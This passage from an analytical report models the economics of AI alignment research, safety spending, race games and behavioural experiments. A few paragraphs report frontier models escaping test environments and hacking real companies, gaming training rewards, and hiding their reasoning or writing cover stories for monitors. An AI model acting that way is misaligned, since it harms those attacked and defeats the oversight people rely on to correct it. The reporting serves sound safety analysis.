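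| 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 42% | 25% |
| 40,000 | 35% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 0.1% |

After 100,000 person-years of alignment research, someone who trusted the exponential model would think failure very unlikely, but someone unsure of the order of magnitude of research needed should still put the chance of failure at one in four.

The best amount of total effort also depends on the curve. Suppose failure costs as much as 92,000 person-years of work. The best total effort is then about 10,000 person-years on the logarithmic curve and 27,000 on the exponential. If failure is ten times as costly, the best effort rises to 100,000 person-years on the logarithmic curve but only to 60,000 on the exponential, because so little risk remains by then.

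If 10,000 person-years of work have failed to produce a solution, D must lie between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Doubling the total to 20,000 then has a 15% chance of success. Under the exponential model, the next 10,000 person-years always have an even chance, however much work has already failed. Cotton-Barratt points out that this kind of update requires researchers to recognise success. That is difficult in alignment, because a model that only seemed to be aligned might pass the same tests as one that was.

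The logarithmic curve assumes that people don't know how much work a solution needs, so it doesn't apply when they have some idea. For example, if a solution also needs 1,000 person-years of routine work, such as building monitoring into every product, no effort below 1,000 person-years can succeed. The formula also assumes that y person-years would certainly be enough. If there is a 30% chance that no solution exists, each doubling of effort adds only 5.3 percentage points to the chance of success, which never exceeds 70%.

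In a later post, Cotton-Barratt considers whole fields of research instead of single problems. If a field had 40 separate problems, with difficulties spread evenly over the same range, and all of them got the same effort, each doubling of effort would solve about three more, and progress would look steady. But the risk would fall steadily only if each solution removed some of the danger. If safety required solutions to two independent problems, 10,000 person-years on each would give a 25% chance of success, compared with 50% for one problem alone.

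### How hard do people think alignment is?

Views on the difficulty of alignment range from a problem that ordinary engineering can solve to one that nobody can solve in principle. Many people's view of Anthropic depends on how hard they think alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if they go well beyond that. Mowshowitz also complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's investor prospectus treats alignment issues as mostly prosaic.

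We can attach invented numbers to these views and ask what each implies about raising total effort from 10,000 to 20,000 person-years:

| View | Plausible difficulty (person-years) | Added chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering is enough | 100 to 10,000 | None, because the solution already exists |
| Hard, and nobody knows how hard | 100 to 1,000,000 | 7.5 points |
| Far beyond present efforts | 100,000 to 100,000,000 | None yet |
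| Impossible in principle | No amount is enough | None |

So optimists and pessimists can agree that doubling the research would achieve little. Someone who thinks all four views are equally likely should expect a gain of about two points.

These views imply different alternatives. On the first, the remaining danger comes from companies that don't apply what researchers already know, so money should go to careful operations, and rules requiring everyone to use the known methods would help a lot. On the third, today's research still counts towards a total that somebody may one day reach, but only with enough time, so delay is valuable. If alignment is impossible, research can help only by showing this convincingly enough that developers stop.

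### Work that money can't hurry

Money can fix some shortages in alignment research. OpenAI says that some of this research depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. The Alignment Project, which funds such research, has £27 million to spend, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026; at that rate, the whole fund would cover less than half a day of Anthropic's spending.

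Research can also be short of time. Suppose a programme has eight experiments that take three months each, and each depends on the result of the last. It also has 120 person-months of other work that researchers can divide freely. Ten researchers would need 24 months for the experiments and 12 for the rest, or 36 in all. A hundred would need just over 25 months, and no number could finish in less than 24. If a rival will deploy a powerful AI in 18 months, a larger budget would not let the programme finish first.

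Some research also can't be done until the systems it concerns exist. For example, a method for catching models that hide their reasoning is hard to test if no existing model does so. OpenAI favours releasing more capable systems gradually, partly because it thinks this reveals problems early and shows what works in practice. Gradual release helps if the early problems resemble the later ones and are mild enough to survive.

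Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a regulator that can move computing power to safety research from a lab's customers or from its capability research. Gan finds that if the computing power comes from customers, safety research should get more of it early on, relative to what customers keep, because early knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. In the scenario with a 75% risk at full speed, such a plan lowers the risk to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received before AI reached its most capable level.

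The advice to start early holds unless safety research quickly becomes more productive, which might well happen if the most important experiments need models that don't exist at the start. Gan also finds that, for the technologies tested, a regulator loses little by fixing the safety share before it knows how safety research works, unless the research also advances capabilities. This is somewhat reassuring if the regulator doesn't know how fast safety research will progress, but not if it suspects the research will fail.

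### Can safety work make the failure worse?

The worst outcome considered so far is wasted research. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures may do harm because they work for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks a friend for chalk. The friend should refuse, because chalk would improve the climber's grip without preventing the fall, and the climber would then fall from higher up.

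Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the power we expect AI to have when it first fails.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

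Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we shouldn't provide AI safety. They treat it as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they ask which premise the reader would give up. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't obviously become more dangerous over time.

Suppose an AI's power grows by one unit a year and a failure does damage equal to the square of its power. Safety measures that postpone the failure from year 2 to year 4 raise the damage from 4 to 16. If the measures also have some chance of preventing failure for good, they are worth having when that chance is above 75%, because the expected damage is then below 4. This threshold depends on how damage grows. If damage can never exceed 10, the chance only has to be above 60%. If even the early failure would kill everyone,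 postponing it does no harm and gives people two more years. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a cap on damage would limit their argument. The argument is strongest for someone who expects early failures to be survivable and later ones not to be.

The answer depends largely on whether failure is certain. Any constant hazard, however small, makes it certain eventually. But a hazard that started at 10% in the first year and halved every year would add up to only 20%, leaving an 82% chance of never failing. Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve so fast, because it depends on fallible people, regulators and off switches, which limit its reliability. Safety also requires precision, while damage does not. (Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye.) Even if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, danger would sometimes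 get ahead by chance, and a later lapse would be worse than an early one. These are good reasons to doubt that the hazard will fall to zero, but they don't rule it out.

One objection to the second premise is that people can limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, but they concede that some measures both help prevent a failure and limit its damage. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and also give them something to grab during a fall, so adding them could be a great idea.

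Another reply is that later failures matter too. Suppose a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is still obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues respond that AI disasters, unlike these attacks, may not be independent. A small early disaster might lead people to take precautions against the next. Safety measures could also make the worst disaster happen sooner, because an AI that seems safe attracts funding.

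That last point is plausible for methods that also make a better product, as learning from human feedback did. It is much less plausible for safety measures such as a test that leads a company to stop training a dangerous model. The third premise is therefore true of some safety work but not all, and a single quantity for safety effort can't represent the difference.

### What the companies spend

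Companies publish little about how much they spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If that week was typical, Anthropic's safety research used at most $600 million of computing power in the third quarter, and probably much less, because the $10 billion total for computing power that quarter also covers serving customers. Safety's share is higher under Gan's baseline, at about 9% of research.

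Anthropic says it publishes how it divides its computing power because outsiders can verify this more easily than most other inputs (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Gan notes that it is hard to tell apart from capability research, and some work is both. Using safety methods also takes computing power, separately from research. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new monitoring added about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring may reduce the danger considerably, but the computing power it uses does not go to research.

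An AI company's pledges are a poor guide to the resources it gives alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team doing this work never got close to this much, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. Nobody had told the team whether it would get an equal amount each year or most of it in the fourth.

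There is less information on staff. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggests, from a rough estimate, that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*).

Gan mentions that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That would be more than five times Anthropic's 6% share. If all developers made a similar increase and kept it up long enough for total effort to grow by the same factor, the chance of success in the 100-to-1,000,000 example would rise by nearly 19 percentage points. That is a large gain for the money, but it would still leave a considerable chance of failure.

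### What the research has achieved

Alignment training has clearly changed how models behave. The best agent in Gray Swan's tests cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred. But a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) says that nobody can yet align AI reliably, and that today's techniques only "nudge AIs" in a better direction. The researcher also points out that models from several developers recently broke out of secure test environments and hacked into real companies without being asked to.

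Doubts are also common inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models entirely.

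Two of their reasons concern methods that used to work better. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at gaming the rewards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them.

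The report's sources are anonymous, "many" could be a small share of the staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. However, some employees have said similar things under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) covered three Anthropic researchers who went public in September, one of whom had just resigned. The companies also didn't dismiss the worry. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

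None of this shows that alignment research doesn't work, because the problem has grown while researchers were working on it. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the difficulty is fixed. Suppose a new generation of models makes alignment ten times as hard, so that the range of effort it might require moves from 100–1,000,000 person-years to 1,000–10,000,000. If total effort meanwhile doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, the chance of success falls from 50% to 33%. Without the extra research, it would have fallen to 25%. Doubling the effort raised the chance of success by as much as it would have before, even though effort and risk both rose over the period.

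AI may change this balance by doing some of the research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists automated alignment research among the work of Google DeepMind's safety teams. If AI raised the total research effort tenfold, the chance of success in the example would rise by 25 percentage points, more than any likely budget increase would achieve. But AI also speeds up capability research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment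 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Another problem with automated safety research is that somebody has to check it. If a model can hide its reasoning from its monitors, it might also produce a safety result with a flaw they miss. People need time to check results carefully, and they can't work much faster just because AI produces more results.

One proposal would tie progress in capabilities to progress in safety. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits on their models, which a lab would not cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures of this kind but sees drawbacks in the main measurement Pachocki suggests. Under such a rule,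 a lab would have to stop at the limit unless its safety research succeeded. Success would allow it to build a more powerful model, so part of the benefit of the research would be extra capability instead of lower risk. The rule would protect people only if the lab could tell whether it had reached the milestone.

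## What changes when nobody knows the risk formula?

To tell whether it had reached such a milestone, a lab would have to know how dangerous its AI was and how far its safety work had reduced the danger. A player in a race model can read both from the risk function. Real developers don't have that function, and they can lack it in several ways:

- They know the shape of the formula but not the numbers in it. For example, they may be sure that risk falls exponentially with spending without knowing how fast.
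- They don't know the shape. The risk might fall in a straight line, exponentially or all at once.
- Each player is confident of a formula, but the players disagree about which one is right.
- Nobody can even put odds on the candidates. Economists call this ambiguity.

Each kind of ignorance affects a race differently, and one of them hardly affects it at all.

### Where race models put the uncertainty

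Most race models include uncertainty about something other than the danger. In the 2013 model, teams may not know one another's capabilities, and later models add luck to the contest. Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would find it in their own interest to halt work on superintelligence. Their model includes uncertainty about whether anyone can build it and who would build it first. They also vary how bad a catastrophe would be, but they fix the chance that a racing state's AI causes one at 15%.

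They take this figure from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. We can use their equations to compare risks across that range, assuming two equally capable states and counting a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 and a catastrophe as −4. With little technological uncertainty, a state that races against one that pauses wins 82% of the time. In the table, we keep that advantage fixed and change only the risk.

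| Risk if a racing state wins | Payoffs if the rival pauses | Payoffs if the rival races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race 0.61, pause 0.50 | Race 0.28, pause 0.02 | Both race |
| 15% | Race 0.20, pause 0.50 | Race −0.18, pause −0.31 | Both race, or both pause |
| 30% | Race −0.41, pause 0.50 | Race −0.85, pause −0.80 | Both pause |

The outcome changes at catastrophe risks of about 8% and 26%, and the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite are compatible with all three outcomes. Depending on which survey is right, a moratorium would need enforcement, only mutual trust, or neither.

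More uncertainty about who will win makes a pause easier in their model. At a 15% risk, only a pause is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 8.9 times the value of winning. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to 2.2 times. They suggest that future work could give each state its own belief about how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Ten million answers to ten million questions

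In Jones's model, a society chooses how much to spend on making AI less dangerous. Jones handles unknown parameters by running 10 million simulations. Each simulation draws every parameter at random from a range in which all values are equally likely, then calculates the best level of spending.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 0 to 1 |
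| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger strikes or passes | 5 to 20 |

Jones finds that the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1% across the runs. It is at least 1% in 65% of them, and it is zero in 33%, usually because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. The average depends heavily on the ranges assumed, and rises to 20.7% if the risk without spending can be as high as 10%. Jones told Stanford's business school that the right number is uncertain but "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

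Each run computes the best choice for a society that knows its parameters, and the 8.1% is an average of those choices. A real society faces a different problem because it has to choose before it learns its parameters.

For example, suppose everything has Jones's baseline values except the share of the risk that spending can remove, which is equally likely to be all or none. A society that knew spending could remove none of the risk would spend nothing, and one that knew it could remove all of it would spend 23.2% of GDP. A society that doesn't know should spend 15.8%, which is more than the 11.6% average of the two. At every level of spending, its expected risk is the same as if it knew that half the risk was removable, and 15.8% is Jones's answer for that case. The first few per cent of GDP reduce the risk so much if spending works that they are worth spending even when there is only a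 50% chance that it does.

The same correction applies to the whole simulation. Solving Jones's equation once, for a society that knows only the five ranges, gives a best choice of between 10% and 11% of GDP. This is fairly close to 8.1%, but zero is no longer a possible answer. Spending is useless in a third of the runs, which is a reason for such a society to spend less, but it can't tell whether it is in one of those runs.

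### Averaging the curves

Jones's simulation varies the numbers in the formula but always keeps the exponential. Someone who doubted the exponential could vary the curve itself in a similar way. In the earlier example, full safety effort costs the developer 10 and a disaster costs 100. If the straight line, the exponential and the threshold are equally likely, the developer's average total cost is 20 with no effort, 15.5 with an effort of 0.46, 9.5 with 0.8 and 10.0 with full effort, so the best choice is 0.8.

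This developer behaves exactly as if it knew one formula, the average of the three. The same is true of a race like the one in the 2013 model if all the teams give the same odds to each curve and care only about their expected payoffs. A modeller can then put the average curve into the game and solve it as before. This is probably the best defence of the known risk function, since the function only has to be the players' shared best guess about AI.

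The defence holds only if the players share a guess, can put odds on the curves, and learn nothing during the race. Learning matters most when risk accumulates over time. Suppose the hazard rate is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year. Using the average of 1% would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving a century. The real chance is 57%, because a world that has lasted several decades is more likely to be one where the rate is zero.

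### Waiting for news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a society should adopt a promising technology while it learns in this way. Each sector of the economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time, after 20 years on average. The damage is one to five times the output of the sectors that use the technology, and half of those sectors cannot switch back.

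Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to 8.4% after twenty years and 3.3% after forty. A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain in output exceeds the damage it can expect, so the sectors that would suffer the least damage switch first. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, it takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

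A better technology can take longer to adopt fully. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first sectors then switch after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones wait longer. They wait because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. Private firms that count only part of the damage will switch too soon. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of a disaster looks low enough.

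Waiting is useful in this model because of two assumptions. The first is that the disaster comes to light at the same rate whether or not anyone has adopted the technology, so a society can learn without adopting it. The second is that people survive the disaster and can act on what they have learnt. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the first assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They accept that early adoption might raise the risk or speed up learning, and leave both possibilities to later work.

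In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) drops the first assumption. If harms show up only when people use AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and it may be better to adopt sooner. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 a year, and a year of use reveals whether it does.

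- If society can withdraw the technology, trying it is worthwhile. The first year has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. In the second year, society keeps the technology only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.6. The total is 0.4.
- If society can't withdraw it, the second year is also worth −0.2, and the total is −0.4.
- If a year of laboratory tests could reveal the same thing, waiting would be best, with nothing in the first year and 0.6 in the second.

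So whether to slow down depends on where the evidence comes from and whether people can reverse course. Gans is mainly considering harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which it is at least possible to learn about by using the technology.

This kind of learning is not possible for the catastrophe in most race models. If the chance of danger is still 20% and the average wait is still 20 years, but the disaster kills everyone and can happen only when people use the technology, then twenty years of use without a disaster would again lower the estimate to 8.4%. People would have run a 12.6% risk of extinction to find this out. Twenty years of waiting would leave the estimate at 20%. What people learned from use would also have no practical value, because each year they survived would lower their estimate and give them no reason to stop, and nobody would be alive to respond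 to a disaster.

A pause for learning therefore makes sense only if people can learn about the catastrophe from something short of it, such as laboratory tests, near misses or small accidents that resemble the large one. Competition can discourage a pause, because a developer that waits for evidence may lose its lead, but it can also encourage one, because that developer may learn from a rival's small accidents without having any of its own.

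### Players who think they are in different games

Such evidence rarely persuades everyone equally, so players may come to the race with different estimates. In the interview, Jones calls the AI race "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it could rely on the other to do so. Game theorists often call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag only if the other does.

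*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, shows that the race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the probability of catastrophe. Two players each choose whether to build a superintelligent AI or pause. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. A player gets W for winning with a safe AI and −W for losing to a rival's safe AI. With probability p, the winner loses control of its AI and both players get −D. If nobody builds, both get 0.

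With W = 1 and D = 9, a player's expected payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Pause | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Build | Build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pause | Build | −1.4 | −2.6 |

A player facing a rival that builds should build too, at either level of risk. The difference lies in how to treat a rival that pauses. At 5%, building is better by 0.5, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is worse by 1.0, and the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria. The change comes where (1 − p)W = pD, or

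p = W/(W + D),

which is 10% here.

The post is partly a reply to the claim that restraint is impossible unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%. That claim would be right if a catastrophe were only about as bad as winning is good. A commenter suggests that winning could be that valuable, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe or live for an extremely long time. If the harm of a catastrophe (D) is 99 times the value of winning (W), the game changes when the probability of catastrophe reaches 1%. Players who agree about the risk may therefore still disagree about which game they are playing.

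Other models have a similar pattern, including the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which has three regions of racing and pacing. Root (2026) also finds, in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation. But in all these models the players know the risk, or at least agree about it.

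Now suppose that one player puts p at 5% and the other at 20%, and each knows the other's view. The optimist thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma and builds whatever its rival does. The worried player would pause if its rival did, but it knows the optimist won't, so it builds too. Both would still prefer an enforced pause, which each values at 0, to racing, which the optimist values at −0.45 and the worried player at −1.8. A treaty to enforce the pause would need a penalty, since the optimist would gain 0.5 by breaking it. Between two worried players, reliable inspections might be enough.

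Even two worried players may race if they misjudge each other. Suppose a player thinks its rival will pause with probability q. Pausing is then the better choice only if

q > (1 − p)W/(pD).

At a risk of 20%, a player will build unless q is above 44%. If both players think the risk is 20% but each believes the other thinks it is 5%, each will estimate q to be well below 44%, and both will build.

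The rivals could tell each other that they are worried, but this would be weak evidence, because an optimist also wants its rival to pause and would claim to be worried if that helped. To be more convincing, a worried side would have to do something an optimist would be reluctant to do, such as giving up computing power before the other side has agreed to anything.

All this assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In a reply to a comment, the post's author notes that the game changes if the loser's AI can cause one too. Suppose each AI has an independent chance p of causing the catastrophe. If a player's rival builds, the player adds to the danger by building too, and does better to pause whenever p is above W/D, or 11% in the example. The game remains a stag hunt only when p is between 10% and 11%. The worried player, who puts p at 20%, would pause even though the optimist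 builds, and the optimist would have no competitor. Whether one optimist draws everyone else into the race therefore depends on whether the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, which is a separate question from the size of p.

Players may also disagree about whose AI is safer. In the example from Tan, a player that thinks its AI is five percentage points safer than its rival's gains an extra 50 from going first. Two rivals can each believe this, and both would then hurry to prevent the other from causing a catastrophe, though at most one of them could be right.

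### Choosing for the worst case

Each of these players assumes a definite probability, even if it is wrong. A player who thinks p could be 5% or 50%, but has no basis for assigning odds to the two values, faces ambiguity. It isn't obvious that this player should average the two, because averaging treats a lack of evidence as evidence that they are equally likely.

The economist Danial Lashkari raised this problem in slides discussing Jones's paper: Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. (The slides carry that date, although Jones's paper is from 2025.) They contain an alternative rule, which is to choose the action a that solves

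max over a, min over π in Π, of π·u(catastrophe) + (1 − π)·u(no catastrophe).

Here π is the probability of catastrophe under action a, u is the value of each outcome, and Π is the set of probabilities that the chooser can't rule out. The chooser assumes the worst probability in Π for each action, then picks the action that does best under that assumption.

Suppose racing pays 1 − p, where p is either 5% or 50%, and pausing pays 0.7 for certain. If both values of p are equally likely, racing has an expected payoff of (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, slightly more than pausing. But racing pays only 0.5 in the worst case, so a player who maximises the worst-case payoff would pause.

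The rule is cautious only about outcomes whose odds are unknown. Suppose a state that pauses might lose to a rival, and nobody can put odds on how the rival would use its victory. The value of pausing then ranges from 0.4 to 1. The midpoint is still 0.7, but the worst case is 0.4, so the rule now favors racing, at 0.5. An official who feared a hostile superpower more than a rogue AI could use the same rule to argue for speed.

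The rule may also make no difference. If the rival will certainly build an equally dangerous AI, a state that pauses faces the same risk p as one that races. Suppose racing is worth 1 − p to the state and pausing is worth 0.7 × (1 − p), because a rival's safe AI is worth less to it than its own. Racing is then better for any p below 100%, so no attitude to ambiguity can favour a pause.

It is also hard to decide which probabilities to include in the set. In the first example, racing is worse than pausing if the highest probability in the set is above 30%, and the lower ones don't matter. So people who can't agree on odds have to agree on which probabilities are too extreme to consider, which may be just as hard. If one of them insists on including p = 99%, that person's view alone determines the decision.

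We can also apply the rule to the 2013 model. There, the two bitter rivals who don't know their capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5 when a winner with safety s succeeds with probability s. The rule's effect depends on which part of the formula is ambiguous.

Suppose first that the rivals are unsure how dangerous AI is overall, so the winner's chance of success is ks, where k could be anything from 0.1 to 1. The worst case is k = 0.1 whatever a team does. If both teams assume the worst case, every payoff shrinks to a tenth but the best choice of s stays at 0.5, so neither team takes more care, even though the risk of disaster may be as high as 95%.

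Suppose instead that the teams are unsure about the shape of the curve. The chance of success is either s or s², and if it is s², a safety level of 1/2 gives only a 1/4 chance of success. For any s below 1, the worst case is s². If the teams plan for that case, the equilibrium condition given earlier, p(s)/p′(s) = µ/(en), becomes s/2 = 1/2, and both choose total safety. With equal odds on the two curves, they would choose about 0.71. So ambiguity can end this race or leave it unchanged. A team takes more care only if it fears that cutting corners is more dangerous than it looks. Fearing that AI is dangerous whatever anyone does doesn't have this effect.

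### Harms that nobody has thought of

Even the worst-case rule requires a list of what might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can write such a list for advanced AI. It contrasts this with the kind of uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can name the possible events but can't give their probabilities. Regulators assessing a new drug, for example, may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. Many harms from AI have not happened yet, and nobody has thought of them.

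Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on the first group tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and colleagues propose writing detailed stories about new catastrophes and asking insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each one. The writers then use the estimates in another round of writing.

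The US government already does part of this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the time and the wind. Such detail gives underwriters a concrete basis for their estimates. Spelling out every step can also calm people, because it sometimes makes a frightening idea look much less likely. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the people who write the scenarios independent of the underwriters.

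The method reduces the number of unimagined harms, but it can't show how many are left. It can also raise the estimated risk when the actual risk hasn't risen. Suppose a company's writers produce ten independent scenarios, and the underwriters give each a 0.5% chance. The estimated total risk is 4.9%. If the writers then think of ten more, each with a 0.2% chance, the estimate rises to 6.8%. The AI is no more dangerous than before, and it is less dangerous if the company uses the new scenarios to prepare. But a regulator who compared developers by their published estimates would rank this company as riskier than a rival that had stopped at ten.

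## How do people behave in experiments when the risk is known or unknown?

Averaging the possible risk formulas and planning for the worst one are both rules for players who reason carefully. To see how people actually choose, researchers have paid volunteers to play small games. In some, the players race each other and know the exact risk formula. In others, they must prevent a shared disaster, sometimes without knowing how much effort that will take.

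### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race model by Han and colleagues into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players got 1 point each, two Unsafe players got 2 each, and if the choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

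From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. The player who finished ahead won 100 points, worth £2, but also risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. As in the original model, this risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The instructions explained this formula, and the screen showed each player's current risk.

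The middle columns below give the expected earnings, in points, of a player who makes the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
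| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting any data that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They added a 10% group later, and people in it chose Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. This difference is doubtful because 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. When the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, neither higher-risk group differs significantly from the 10% group.

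The table partly justifies the participants' behaviour. At both 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two plans does best by matching its rival, so the game is a stag hunt. But players can also adapt during the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports a model in which players copy successful strategies, including ones that repeat the rival's last move. The predicted rate of Unsafe choices falls from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. To fit what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to add a lot of random behaviour and let payoffs influence the players only weakly.

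Attitudes to risk didn't help predict behaviour either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would choose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a probability of 50% to 70%.

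The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of a participant choosing Unsafe, but this result is barely significant. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead link a lead to slightly more Unsafe choices. The effect of being ahead is hard to separate from the habits that put a player there, because Unsafe choices build a lead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

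### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the two-player game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of them have published rates for each level of risk:

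| Model | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
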